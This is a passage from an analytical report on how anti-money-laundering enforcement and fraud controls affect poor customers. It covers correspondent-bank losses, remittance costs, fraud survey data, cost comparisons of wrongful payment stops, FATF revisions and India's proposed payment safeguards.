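These results can both be right. Many banks in a greylisted country keep their correspondents, so an average over the whole country understates the damage to clients of the banks that lose them. A firm may also send fewer, larger payments, which would lower the payment count without reducing trade. However, Borchert and De Haas found an effect on whole economies when they widened their analysis to 17 countries in emerging Europe. After US enforcement tightened in 2014, export growth was 8 percentage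 points lower in countries that lost many correspondents than in those that lost few or none. That comparison is weaker than the one between firms, because countries differ in many other ways.

### What happened to remittances

Rice and von Peter found that most countries received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012, despite having fewer correspondent banks, and that the cost of sending money had fallen in most countries. If closures had cut families off on a large scale, remittances should have fallen and become more expensive.

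Other banks could usually carry the payments. Rice and von Peter used data on deposits between banks to map possible routes among 214 countries and territories, which form nearly 46,000 pairs. At least 14% of pairs had a direct link. Another 74% could connect through one intermediary country and 6% through two. Banks in eight places could not receive payments by any of these routes, and those in four Pacific islands could not send them either.

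Even when a payment can still get through, it may be slow or expensive. If the trader's bank loses its account in New York, it might open one with a larger bank in a neighbouring country that still has a New York correspondent. Her brother's $200 then passes through an extra bank, which makes its own checks and may charge its own fee. In Borchert and colleagues' survey, banks that still had correspondent services reported that the price rose by 35% on average between 2017 and 2019.

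Higher costs for banks do not always raise prices for people sending money. Competition from mobile services and money-transfer companies helped lower remittance prices, and cheaper technology may have hidden the effect of lost correspondents. Still, Rice and von Peter find that prices generally fell less where more correspondents had left. They also note that every country where prices rose had lost correspondents, but this is weak evidence because nearly every country had.

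The Center for Global Development's *Are Anti–Money Laundering Policies Hurting Poor Countries?* (2015) reports a similar gap. In 2009, G8 leaders set out to cut the cost of remittances by about 5 percentage points within five years. The cost of sending money from G20 countries to "high risk" countries hardly changed, while the cost to "less risky" countries fell by slightly more than one point, or just over $2 on a $200 transfer. Anti-money laundering rules may account for only part of the gap, because high-risk countries often have other problems that make transfers expensive, such as conflict or a lack of local banks.

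Sending $200 abroad cost an average of 6.5%, or $13, in early 2025, according to Smets. Sending money within a country over a fast payment system typically costs much less than 1%. The loss of correspondent banks is only one reason for the difference, along with currency exchange and the repeated checks.

Official remittance totals can also miss a change in how money travels. A worker whose usual company has lost its bank account may give cash to a friend who is flying home, or use an unlicensed dealer. The Center for Global Development's *The Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies* (2015) put formal remittances at more than $400 billion in 2014, and informal ones at $130 billion or more. The family may still get money sent informally, but it has less protection if the dealer disappears, and the police have fewer records if the money belongs to a criminal.

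### Closing accounts by sector

The best-known case of a bank cutting off a whole sector came in 2013, when the British bank Barclays told many money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, the biggest company sending money to Somalia. Barclays argued that some firms in the sector lacked the checks needed to spot crime. HSBC had received its $1.9 billion fine a few months earlier.

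Somalia had almost no working domestic banks with links abroad, and Rice and von Peter cite an estimate that remittances were worth more than 25% of its national income. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction in November 2013, which kept its Barclays account open while the case continued. The two sides settled in 2014, and Barclays closed the account later that year, after Dahabshiil had time to make other arrangements.

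Dahabshiil still sends money to Somalia, so the closure did not cut the country off. That does not prove the risk was small, because Dahabshiil was a large company that could pay for lawyers and had more than a year to find other banks. A smaller company with a month's notice might have shut down.

Standard Chartered wrote to thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates saying it would close their accounts within a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*. The article links banks' wider retreat from countries they considered high-risk to penalties like BNP Paribas's.

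These decisions can be rational for each bank and still work badly overall. The Center for Global Development's 2015 working-group report, *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries*, states that money laundering and terrorist financing seriously harm poor countries as well as rich ones, but focuses on the side effects of the policies against them. If the last regulated company leaves a corridor, honest workers and criminals both have to use channels the authorities can barely monitor.

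### The Pacific and the Caribbean

Small islands have the fewest alternative routes for payments. The average country in Melanesia exchanged payments directly with 59 others in 2011 and with 29 in 2022, according to the CPMI. In the Caribbean, the average fell from 35 to 19. Melanesia also lost the largest share of its dollar links, 76%. This loss matters because about half the value of all SWIFT payments is in dollars.

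Payments themselves often kept growing. Over the same years, the number of payment messages rose by 38% in Vanuatu, 43% in Fiji and 170% in Jamaica. Some of this growth may come from transfers passing through more banks, since one transfer can then produce several messages. Even so, most customers in these countries could evidently still send money abroad and receive it, through fewer foreign banks.

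Losing correspondent banks is dangerous because so much then depends on each one that remains. In its *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project*, the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political organisation, calls the number of correspondents "unsustainably low" and a threat to the whole Pacific financial system. It names seasonal workers and small firms among those at risk. The Forum has a reason to stress the danger because it is seeking support for the region, but the CPMI's counts do show an exceptional decline.

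Vanuatu's financial services regulator warned in early 2026 that blacklisting was hurting families and businesses (PINA, *Blacklisting squeeze hits Vanuatu families and businesses, the regulator VFSC warns*, 2026). The Asian Development Bank and its partners have since moved to protect the region's access to global banking (PINA, *ADB, partners move to safeguard Pacific access to global banking*, 2026). Public support of this kind makes sense under the break-even model. In the earlier example, a subsidy of $20,000 a year would keep the small country's bank connected, which is probably far less than its customers would lose if the correspondent left.

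### Would AI screening bring banks back?

Optimists about automated screening argue that it lowers the fixed cost of each relationship, so banks should return to countries they left. If software halved that cost in the example, to $40,000, the correspondent would earn $20,000 a year from the small country's bank, even with a possible penalty of $2 billion. Borchert and colleagues' survey offers some support, because the most common explanation for withdrawals was that the business did not justify the cost of the checks.

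Banks can make checks cheaper without AI. Smets describes Project Mandala, a BIS experiment in which the sender's bank checks a payment once against all the rules that apply to it and attaches a "proof of compliance". The other banks verify the proof instead of repeating the checks. The project has tested this for sanctions and for limits on moving capital, and plans to add other rules. It would save more when a payment passes through a long chain of banks, as it must for countries with few correspondents. But a correspondent would probably still make its own checks unless its regulator accepted the proof as a defence.

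Sceptics reply that banks leave because they fear the penalty, which cheaper screening doesn't remove. If the possible penalty in the example were $4 billion, the fixed cost would have to fall by 75% before the correspondent broke even on the small bank. At $5 billion, the expected penalty would use up all the fee income, so even free screening would leave no profit.

Better software might also catch more criminal payments and so reduce the chance of a penalty, which could matter more than the saving on staff. But if most large banks adopted it, regulators might treat its detection rate as the minimum and penalise a bank that missed what a rival's software would have caught. The software may also produce more alerts, and someone has to investigate each one.

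The surveyed banks blamed costs and enforcement about equally, and enforcement is one of the main reasons that checks became expensive. The sceptics therefore overstate their case if they mean that costs are irrelevant, and cheaper screening should save some relationships that are close to breaking even. It is less likely to revive relationships that have already ended, because a correspondent has to investigate a returning bank from the beginning. If the investigation cost $100,000, a relationship earning $20,000 a year would take five years to recover that sum, and a new blacklisting could end the relationship before then.

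Trade Treasury Payments reports that the decline in correspondent links slowed through 2024 and 2025, but that the network is still smaller than before 2014. The slowdown doesn't show whether cheaper screening helped, because the decline could also have slowed after banks had dropped most of the relationships they considered unprofitable. A better test would compare correspondents that automated their checks early with similar ones that did so late, and count how many banks from small or blacklisted countries each group kept or took back.

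Even if banks return, their software may treat the country itself as a warning sign. Suppose a correspondent bank stops any payment with at least a 1% chance of being criminal. Before the country is considered, the brother's $200 transfer has a 0.2% chance. If the model multiplies the odds by ten for a blacklisted country, the chance rises to about 2% and the bank stops the payment, though it would allow an identical transfer to a country that isn't on the list.

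The higher score would be accurate if payments to that country were ten times as likely to be criminal, though it would still harm honest senders. But a blacklist mostly records weaknesses in a country's laws and supervision, not the rate of crime in $200 family transfers, so a developer who turned it directly into a multiplier of ten would be guessing. Removing the country from the model might not help, since the currency and the receiving bank's code would still identify it.

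A model that scores each payment could still be much better than closing the account. If it wrongly stopped 1% of honest transfers to the trader's country, the other 99% would arrive, but after an exit none would arrive by that route. The correspondent could also check the stopped payments to find out whether the country's score was too high. After leaving, it would handle no payments from the country and so have no new evidence to correct the score.

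## Comparing the harm of fraud with the harm of exclusion

Fraud also drives people out of digital finance. A trader who loses her savings to a scam may go back to cash, just like one whose bank freezes her account. Either is harder on poorer traders, who have less to fall back on. A control that prevents enough fraud could therefore keep more people in digital finance than it shuts out. Testing this means comparing what fraud victims lose with what legitimate customers lose when the control blocks them by mistake, and researchers know far more about the victims.

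### How many people lose money

Interviewers for the widest survey, the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), asked mobile-phone owners whether a stranger had called or texted them in the past 12 months to ask for money. Of 64,663 people, 22% said yes. A follow-up question, listed in the household-survey catalogue IHSN (2026), was whether they had sent the money. Only 1,232 had, or 1.9% of the 64,663. These figures are not weighted by population, and they leave out people who lost money in other ways, such as a SIM swap.

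The problem is much worse in some countries. In Ghana, 8% of phone users had received such a message and paid, according to a report on the Findex results by the news site MyJoyOnline. Another 32% had received one but not paid, so about one in five of those contacted sent money.

Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation, asks about fraud more broadly, counting any attempt to trick someone into sharing financial information or authorising a payment. For *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025*, Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,001 people in markets who had used digital finance in the past year. Over that year, 61% had experienced an attempt and 9% had lost money. Victims' median loss in their most recent incident was $22, or 23% of a typical household's monthly income.

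IPA used similar methods in three other countries. The *Kenya 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2025) found that 14% of respondents had lost money in the past year, with a median loss of $19. The share was 6% in the *Tanzania 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026), with a median loss of $24, and 8% in the *Philippines 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026). The Ugandan and Kenyan samples are not nationally representative. For example, half of the Ugandan respondents lived in cities, compared with 19% of the country's digital finance users.

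Surveys in the same country can produce very different results when they ask different questions. GASA's *State of Scams in Kenya* (2026), from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, found that 36% of 1,230 adults had suffered "financial or data loss", which includes people who lost data but no money. The card company Visa cites a 2021 result from FinAccess, Kenya's national household survey, that nearly half of mobile-money users had lost money within a year. FinAccess has the stronger design. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey Launch Presentation* (2024) describes face-to-face interviews, with results weighted to represent everyone aged 16 and over.

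Visa does not give the wording of the 2021 question. If the question covered any lost money, the answers may have included transfers to a wrong number, which 27% of Ugandan payment users have made at some point. The difference between nearly half in 2021 and 14% in 2025 is therefore not good evidence that fraud fell.

It is also unclear whether poorer people are defrauded more often. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, surveyed 3,000 people in eight countries and found that 52% of those in more vulnerable circumstances had been scammed, compared with 19% of the less vulnerable. In Uganda, however, educated and urban people were more likely to report losing money, perhaps because they use more services or recognise fraud more readily. Poorer victims find a loss harder to absorb. Half of the Ugandan respondents would struggle to raise $52 within a month, and 81% of the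 Kenyan respondents would struggle to raise $100.

The evidence on women is similarly mixed. Women's World Banking's *Socially Engineered Financial Fraud and Scams* argues that women face distinct risks, and cites a survey in Côte d'Ivoire in which 16% of women and 12% of men had lost money to a scam. It also acknowledges that the Findex shows no gender difference worldwide. Blackmon and colleagues found no significant difference in how many men and women had experienced a scam attempt, though women were more often targeted several times a month.

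Fear may keep more women away from digital finance than fraud itself does. Women's World Banking cites research by the non-profit Accion in which 62% of women who chose not to use digital finance had security fears. Among women who chose not to use formal banking, only 10% gave fear of fraud as a reason. The two groups are different, but the gap suggests that the worries women mention are not always what keeps them from using a service.

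### Whether victims leave

Most fraud victims in Uganda kept using digital finance. Blackmon and colleagues found that 10% cut their use of all services, 9% left the provider and 7% stopped using the service entirely. These percentages are based on few people. The 7% is about 15 respondents if the question covered everyone who had ever lost money, or about six if it covered only the past year's victims. The survey also excluded anyone who had not used digital finance in the past year, so it missed victims who had left for good.

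CGAP's post reports that 11% of users in Peru who experienced fraud stopped using digital finance. According to *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* (Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga, 2026), however, the 11% refers to users exposed to any of several problems, including network failures and misuse of data as well as fraud, so it is weaker evidence of the harm of fraud than it looks. The figure comes from a nationally representative survey of 1,007 users. In a similar survey of 1,043 users in Rwanda, 15% had lost money to fraud, and 10% had reduced their use because of fraud or other problems.

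Customers who leave a provider do not necessarily leave digital finance. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Financial Scams and Consumer Trust* (2025), a survey of 15,110 Americans commissioned by the payments company Block, found that nearly one in five scam victims left their bank. Most Americans can easily open an account elsewhere, but in Kenya one provider has nearly the whole mobile-money market, so a customer who leaves it may have no alternative.

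None of these surveys compares victims with similar people who were not defrauded, so they cannot show how many victims would have left anyway. An experiment could come closer to showing this. *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* (Barasa, 2026) describes a registered trial that gives randomly chosen Kenyans accurate information about how common scams are, then measures whether they use digital services more or less. The registration contains no results yet.

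A badly handled complaint may drive people away too. In Uganda, 36% of people who were dissatisfied with the outcome of a complaint changed, reduced or stopped their use of digital finance, compared with 16% of those who were satisfied. The shares were 42% and 29% in the Philippines, and 31% and 10% in the 2026 update of IPA's *Kenya 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey*. People with the worst problems are probably less satisfied and more likely to leave, so better complaint handling might not close the whole gap.

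### What a wrongful stop costs

No survey cited here measures what honest customers lose when a fraud control stops them. The closest evidence concerns people who lost access to their accounts for other reasons. In Uganda, 47% of respondents had at some time stopped using a payment provider, most of them because of account problems such as a forgotten password or a lost phone or SIM card. At least 23% of all respondents had stopped for this reason, while at most 2% were victims who left because of fraud.

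This shows that losing access to an account is a common reason for leaving a provider. It does not show that fraud controls shut out ten times as many people as fraud does, because people can also lose access by forgetting a password, and many of those who left probably switched to another provider. Account problems were also the main reason for leaving in Tanzania, where 45% had left a provider. In Kenya, 37% had left, mostly because they had no money to send or no longer needed the service.

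Getting an account back takes time and money. Nearly a fifth of Ugandans who complained about any problem spent money on it, for example on phone calls or travel, at an average of $4.32 each. Proving ownership may be even harder, because 36% of respondents used a SIM card registered in someone else's name.

A trader with a frozen balance may need to borrow to buy stock, but the freeze could also cut off her usual lender, since mobile-money operators provide half of all loans in the Ugandan survey. If it stops her repaying an existing loan, she may default. She could turn to relatives or an informal lender, or miss several days of sales. These harms are plausible, but nobody has measured how often they occur. If she then goes back to cash, she also stops building the payment record that might help her get a loan later. Accion's *Empowering women against digital fraud* describes the same harm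 for women who withdraw from digital services after a scam.

The claim that AI fraud checks in mobile finance produce false positives in more than a quarter of cases does not fill this gap. It appears to come from *AI-Driven Cybersecurity in Mobile Financial Services* (Mollik and Majeed, 2025), which surveyed a convenience sample of 151 users. In the published peer-review record, Mollik and Majeed tell a reviewer that 38% of respondents had experienced false positives, but in the next round the reviewer puts the figure at about 27% of users.

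Both numbers are shares of people who remembered a false alarm, not shares of payments or alerts. If each person had made 100 payments and errors were random, a false-positive rate of about 0.3% would be enough for 27% of them to experience at least one false alarm. The survey also has no transaction data, so it cannot show that any of the alarms were false or that AI caused them.

Companies' opinions of their own systems are no better a measure. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, reports in *Fraud in the Age of AI* that 50% of institutions in Asia-Pacific rate their false positives as high or very high. In Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* (2026), 83% of industry leaders say that AI has reduced false positives and the loss of customers. Both could be true, since a rate can fall and still be high, but neither figure shows how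 many customers were stopped.

### A comparison for 100,000 customers

The Ugandan figures allow a rough comparison of the two harms for an operator with 100,000 customers. The assumptions about its new fraud control are invented because no operator has published real figures.

- Customers lose $5.54 a year each to fraud, the Ugandan average when people who lost nothing are included. The total is $554,000, shared among 9,000 victims who lose about $62 each.
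- The control prevents a quarter of these frauds. That is 2,250 frauds, worth $138,500.
- Each customer makes 100 payments a year, and the control wrongly stops 0.1% of them. That is 10,000 wrongful stops.
- A stop that lasts a day costs the household a day's income, about $3.20, plus $0.86 for calls and travel (a fifth of customers spending $4.32). The total is $4.06.
- A stop that lasts a year costs a full day's income each day for the first week. After that it costs a tenth as much per day, because the household adapts by using cash or another operator. The total is about $138.

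Wrongful stops cost honest customers $40,600 in total if each lasts a day, and the control then prevents more than three times as much harm as it causes. If each lasts a year, the total is $1.38 million, ten times what the control saves. The harm caused equals the harm prevented when each stop lasts about four days.

Real stops would vary in length. If 93% ended within a day and the other 7% lasted a year, the harm would roughly equal the benefit, and the long stops would cause most of the harm. An operator could therefore do more good by finding and ending the long stops than by shortening the rest by a few hours.

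Preventing fraud also keeps some customers from leaving. If 7% of victims would have stopped using the service, as in Uganda, the control retains about 158 people. At $138 each, that adds roughly $22,000 to its benefit. But if more than 1.6% of the 10,000 wrongful stops make a customer leave, the control drives out more people than it retains.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the control wrongly stopped only 0.01% of payments, it would break even even if every stop lasted a year. A fingerprint check in Jharkhand failed to reduce missing grain, and if the control likewise prevented no fraud, even day-long stops would do harm with no benefit. The average fraud loss of $62 is far above the median of $22 because a few people lose large sums. If the control caught only frauds of typical size, it would save about $49,500, barely more than the cost of day-long stops.

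### When a dollar counts for more

Adding up losses in dollars treats a $10 loss as equally bad for a rich household and a poor one. A common alternative weights each dollar in inverse proportion to income, so that $1 lost by a household on $48 a month counts three times as much as $1 lost by a household on $144.

The median household in the Ugandan survey has about $96 a month. This comparison assumes that fraud victims have $144 a month and wrongly stopped customers have $48. The table shows the results with and without income weights, which give a dollar lost by the median household a weight of one.

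| | Fraud losses prevented | Cost if every stop lasts a day | Cost if every stop lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the median income | $138,500 | $40,600 | $1.38 million |
| Victims richer, stopped customers poorer, no weights | $138,500 | $24,600 | $0.69 million |
| The same people, with income weights | $92,300 | $49,200 | $1.39 million |

Without weights, the control looks better because the stopped customers are poor, and a poor household loses fewer dollars when it loses a day's income. The control would then be worthwhile as long as stops lasted less than about 18 days, compared with just over two days when weights are applied.

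The Ugandan survey somewhat supports the assumption that fraud victims are better off than the people wrongly stopped, but the Consumers International survey suggests the opposite. If victims were equally poor but still lost the same sums, the weights would increase both sides of the comparison equally and the limit would stay at about 18 days. To settle this, we would need income data for both groups, but operators could at least compare their usual balances.

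### Where the two sides disagree

Payment firms and many regulators see security as the basis of inclusion, because people will not keep money where they expect to lose it. Visa argues that inclusion programmes have often put fast access before safety and should aim to improve users' financial health, not just open more accounts. The OECD calls scams and fraud the top risk facing financial consumers. In a World Bank survey cited by Chang and colleagues, 59% of financial authorities in 30 countries agreed.

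Support for fraud protection extends well beyond companies that sell it, such as Visa and Mastercard. Women's World Banking, which campaigns for women's access to finance, wants regulators to require waiting periods for risky account changes and set minimum standards for AI fraud monitoring. New users who cannot yet recognise a scam may benefit most from protection that works automatically. However, some of the group's evidence consists of simple before-and-after comparisons. It credits Vietnam's digital identity platform with contributing to a reported 59% fall in fraud, but the country's central bank attributes the fall to its own account clean-up.

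Critics such as Vota and Kushwaha emphasise the people whom the controls stop by mistake, who often have little power to appeal. The surveys support the concern about appeals. Among people who had lost money through fraud, unclear fees or poor service, only 27% in Uganda and 16% in the Philippines sought redress. Consumers International found that 61% of more vulnerable users had problems seeking redress, compared with 38% of less vulnerable ones. Few complaints are therefore weak evidence that a control makes few mistakes, although missing data do not show that the burden is large either.

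The two sides can see the same measure very differently. Visa lists Nigeria's Bank Verification Number among the protections against fraud, but one customer's bank restricted her account partly because she lacked one. Controls can also damage the trust they are meant to protect. Thai customers, for example, withdrew cash because they feared their accounts would be frozen. Chang and colleagues, who favour stronger defences, accept that overly aggressive ones may exclude people with basic phones, poor connections or no proper identification.

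Much of this disagreement is about facts. Operators could largely settle that part by publishing how many honest customers never return and how much fraud each control prevents, as well as counts of stopped payments and waiting times. A randomised trial like the one in Jharkhand would give better evidence than a national fall in fraud.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Someone who counts every dollar equally may approve of a control that someone who gives more weight to losses by the poor would reject. Some people think a bank has a stronger duty not to freeze an honest customer's money than to protect another customer from a thief. Defenders of strict controls can reply that a bank also makes a choice when it leaves out a protection it knows would work.

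The people protected from fraud are also usually different from those wrongly stopped. In the example with day-long stops, the 2,250 people spared a fraud could compensate everyone wrongly stopped and still be $97,900 better off in total. Without that compensation, the wrongly stopped customers bear the cost of protecting other people.

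## Controls that reduce both kinds of error

If a bank can only accept or refuse a customer, a stricter threshold reduces fraud but excludes more legitimate customers. The bank can do better by limiting the harm from each mistake or by finding out more about the customer before it decides. Several controls are designed to do this, though few have had a proper trial.

### Accounts that start small

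The low starting limits on a tiered account restrict the damage a fraudster can do. In India, for example, a customer can open a "small account" with only a photograph and a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank officer. The account can receive up to ₹100,000 a year, hold up to ₹50,000 and pay out up to ₹10,000 a month. It lasts for one year, or two years if the holder shows that she has applied for an identity document.

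These limits suit welfare recipients better than traders. The yearly limit of ₹100,000 is about ₹274 a day, or less than $3, and the vegetable trader probably takes in more than that in a morning. A small account also cannot receive money from abroad until the holder has fully proved her identity, so the trader's brother would have to send his $200 some other way.

In August 2025, India's finance ministry counted about 560 million accounts under PMJDY, the government's basic-account programme, although roughly 23% were inoperative. The total includes accounts that people opened with full documents, so it does not show how many people needed the lighter checks.

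A government can also withdraw the lighter checks. Nigeria's lowest account tier once required no proof of identity and let the holder keep up to ₦300,000, about $200 at 2025 exchange rates. The limits have stayed low, but holders have needed an identity number since the central bank's order of December 2023.

The usual argument against low-tier accounts is that criminals use them as mule accounts. The limits on these accounts slow this down. The average digital payment fraud reported in India in 2025 was about ₹82,000, so a gang would need nine small accounts to pay that sum out within a month. A gang that recruits mules cheaply may still be willing to use that many. But full identity checks don't solve the problem either, because many mules are real people who rent out accounts in their own names.

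*Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a Reserve Bank of India discussion paper from April, suggested that ordinary accounts should also have a default limit of ₹2.5 million (about $27,000) on the money each can receive in a year. A customer could exceed the limit by showing a genuine need. Otherwise the bank would hold any excess and send it back after 30 days unless she satisfied the bank that the payment was genuine.

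Most poor customers would never reach this ceiling, but a shop with sales of ₹7,000 a day (about $75) would, even if it made little profit. Its owner might have no financial records to show the bank. A mule account could also receive the proceeds of about 30 average-sized frauds before the ceiling took effect.

### What the Financial Action Task Force changed

Simplified due diligence means lighter identity checks where the risk is lower. A bank might accept a letter from a local official in place of an identity card, or verify some details after the account opens. For years, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) let each country decide whether to permit this. Under the old text of Recommendation 1, countries that identified lower risks "may decide to allow" simplified measures (FATF, 2024, consultation draft). Under the replacement text, they "should allow and encourage" them.

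FATF adopted the change in February 2025. In its standards, "should" means a requirement, and FATF describes the new duty as explicit. Financial firms must also consider varying their checks with the type and level of risk. Supervisors must take account of what a firm has already done to reduce a risk, so that they don't push the firm into excessive checks.

The revision also affects people who open accounts by phone. FATF's standards used to list remote dealings with customers as an example of potentially higher risk, which gave banks a reason to demand more from these customers than from those at a counter. The standards now list remote dealings as an example of potentially higher risk only where the firm has not taken appropriate steps to reduce that risk. A good liveness check could be one of those steps, although it would also shut out some of the people the change is meant to help.

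In June 2025 FATF followed up with new, non-binding guidance that sets out no single model, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025). FATF's summary gives three examples. In Sweden, banks can confirm an asylum seeker's identity online with the migration agency. Dutch banks have agreed on how to treat low, neutral and high-risk dealings with countries on the EU's high-risk list, as an alternative to avoiding those countries altogether. Singapore's banks offer limited accounts, with closer monitoring, to people they consider high-risk, including some with convictions for serious financial crime.

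If a bank in Singapore can safely give a convicted fraudster a restricted account, there seems little reason to refuse one to an honest trader with a worn identity card.

FATF named financial exclusion as a money-laundering risk in 2011, because people without accounts use cash and informal dealers that the authorities can't see, according to a draft of the guidance (FATF, 2025). Banks in many countries still demanded full documents, so guidance alone may not change much. This time, however, FATF has also revised the method its assessors use, and a country could get a worse assessment for refusing to allow simpler checks.

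But the duty applies only where a country has identified lower risks, which takes evidence. BVI FSC's *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025), a presentation by the British Virgin Islands' financial regulator, stresses that robust risk assessments support inclusion. A country that has never studied its thin-file customers may struggle to show that they are low-risk. Even where the law allows lighter checks, a bank may avoid them if it expects to be penalised for any criminal who gets through.

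FATF is also asking for more information about cross-border payments. A June 2025 change to Recommendation 16 makes the details that accompany these payments more consistent and requires tools against fraud and error (FATF, 2025). A tool that compares the recipient's name with the name on the account could catch a misdirected payment, but it could also stop the brother's transfer because the two countries spell the trader's name differently.

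### An extra check in place of a refusal

An operator can respond to moderate suspicion without turning a customer away. It can delay the transfer, lower her limit for a day or ask her to prove the payment is hers.

The earlier cost example shows why this can reduce both kinds of error. A missed fraud costs $200 and a wrongful refusal costs $32, counting the customer's loss as well as the bank's. If the bank can only approve or refuse, it should refuse anyone whose probability of fraud is above 14%. Suppose it can also ask for an extra check that costs an honest customer $1 in time and trouble, stops 80% of fraudsters and wrongly fails 2% of honest customers. The cheapest response at each level of risk is then as follows.

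| Probability of fraud | Bank that can only accept or refuse | Bank that can also ask for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Accept | Accept |
| 1% to 14% | Accept | Check |
| 14% to 43% | Refuse | Check |
| Above 43% | Refuse | Refuse |

The check catches fraud in the second row that the bank used to let through, and it allows the bank to accept honest customers in the third row whom it used to refuse. Its value depends on who can pass it. If 20% of honest customers with cheap phones fail, the bank should use the check on customers with such phones only when the probability of fraud is between about 4% and 38%.

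Extra identity checks don't stop scams in which victims send the money themselves. According to the Reserve Bank's discussion paper, account takeover fraud is now negligible in India, and most frauds are payments that the victims authorised. Criminals who pretend to be a policeman or a grandson rely on hurry and fear, so delaying the payment may work better than asking for another password.

### India's one-hour delay

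The discussion paper proposed a one-hour wait before any transfer of ₹10,000 or more to an individual or small business. The sender could cancel during that hour, and the bank could ask her to confirm anything unusual. The delay would have covered UPI transfers, according to Reuters' *India mulls payment lags, checks for senior citizens as digital fraud rises* (2026).

The threshold would have spared most small payments. Transactions above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported frauds but 98.5% of the money lost. If those shares hold for the 2.8 million frauds and ₹229 billion reported in 2025, the average loss was about ₹179,000 ($1,900) above the threshold and about ₹2,200 ($24) below it. The delay would have covered nearly all the money lost but fewer than half the victims, and it would probably have missed the poorest.

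An hour may also be too short, because Thai victims take 20 hours on average to report a fraud. A few very late reports may raise that average, but it suggests that many victims would still believe the fraudster when the hour ended.

A flat delay also affects many honest people. Suppose fraud is as rare among these transfers as accepted fraud is on Brazil's Pix, and the delay prevents a fifth of it. For each fraud, the bank would delay nearly 18,000 transfers and save an average of $380, or about 2 cents per transfer. The delay would be worthwhile only if an hour's wait cost honest senders less than that. Large transfers probably attract more fraud than the average Pix payment, but even at ten times the rate, the benefit would be only 21 cents per transfer.

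The delay is easier to justify if the bank applies it only to suspicious transfers. If a model flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, and these included half the fraud, the benefit would be just over a dollar per delayed transfer. Britain and Singapore both target their delays. According to the discussion paper, a British bank can hold a payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and must tell the customer why. Banks in Singapore impose at least 12 hours of restrictions after a risky step, such as activating digital banking on a new device or paying someone for the first time.

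Delay does most harm to people who need to pay at once. A family may owe a hospital deposit, or a trader may be buying from a wholesaler who doesn't know her and won't load her crates until the money arrives. The proposal exempted payments to merchants, but many small sellers take money into personal accounts, so their customers' larger payments would still have waited. Senders could exempt a trusted recipient or an urgent payment, but the Reserve Bank acknowledged that a fraudster can talk a victim into using the exemption.

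The Reserve Bank then dropped the mandatory delay. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) and Punjabi Jagran's *RBI New Rules* (2026) report that the draft directions of 23 November 2026 leave it out.

### A trusted person and a stop switch

Under the November draft, a customer could name an adult to approve her electronic transfers above an amount she chooses. If that person didn't approve a transfer within an hour, the bank would cancel it. The arrangement would not apply to UPI transfers, merchant payments or recurring payments.

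In April the Reserve Bank of India suggested requiring a trusted person's approval for transfers above ₹50,000 by people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities. Transfers above that amount account for about 92% of the value of reported fraud. The requirement is attractive because a son or neighbour reached by phone is unlikely to have been deceived as well.

Requiring a trusted person's approval would have shut some people out of their own money. An elderly widow may know nobody suitable, or the person she chooses may be asleep, without phone signal or stealing from her. Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) raised questions about autonomy in the April proposals, and the Reserve Bank noted that someone with no legal interest in an account could block payments from it.

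Making the scheme voluntary removes most of this harm, though a controlling husband could still pressure his wife to sign up. It probably also removes much of the benefit, because many victims never expected to be tricked and so would be unlikely to join. Leaving out UPI narrows the protection further.

The draft would also let customers set their own limits, for example on a single payment or a day's total, and switch off payment channels they don't use. MK explains in *RBI draft* that a "Stop Switch" would immediately block all new payments from an account. The account could still receive money, and the bank could still collect loan instalments. For a customer who has just lost her phone, this is much better than a freeze because she decides when it starts and can end it by proving who she is.

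One option raised in the April paper could do more harm. It would switch off digital payments on new accounts until the customer turns them on, which would make a stolen identity less useful but add a step for people who have never used digital payments. The Reserve Bank is taking comments on the November draft until 14 December 2026, and most of it would take effect on 1 July 2027.

### Different thresholds for different records

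A bank can also set a higher threshold for customers with thin files. In the earlier bell-curve example, a single threshold of 2 wrongly flagged 2.28% of honest customers with long records and 9.12% of those with thin ones. Raising the threshold to 3 for thin records would lower their false-positive rate to 2.28%, but the share of fraud caught in that group would fall from 75% to 50%.

Among 100,000 thin-file customers, of whom 1% are fraudsters, the change would spare about 6,800 honest people and miss about 250 more frauds. If each wrongful refusal does $32 of harm and each missed fraud does $200, the change would prevent $217,000 of harm and cause $50,000. A bank that counts only its own loss of $2 per refusal would save less than $14,000, so it would reject the change if it had to bear the fraud losses.

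Developers can instead look for models whose error rates are already similar across groups. In the best search at a European bank, this lowered the detection rate by 4.4 percentage points. But it works only for groups the bank can identify, and developers have to repeat the search as fraud changes.

Where the law forbids lenders to use gender in decisions, a bank that sets separate thresholds for women and men may break it, even if the purpose is to treat them more equally. A threshold based on the length of a customer's record is probably easier to defend, because it reflects how much the bank knows about the customer.

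Fraudsters may also exploit a more lenient threshold for thin records by opening new accounts. The natural answer is a low limit on the sums that new accounts can move, since the bank can tolerate missing more fraud when each case takes only a small amount.

### Letting a few borderline cases through

A bank can measure its wrongful refusals by accepting a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, leaving out the riskiest. Suppose it receives 1,000,000 applications a year and would normally refuse 50,000. It still refuses the 10,000 with the highest fraud scores, but accepts 1,000 of the 40,000 borderline applicants at random. After some months, 60 of those accepted turn out to be fraudsters and 940 do not.

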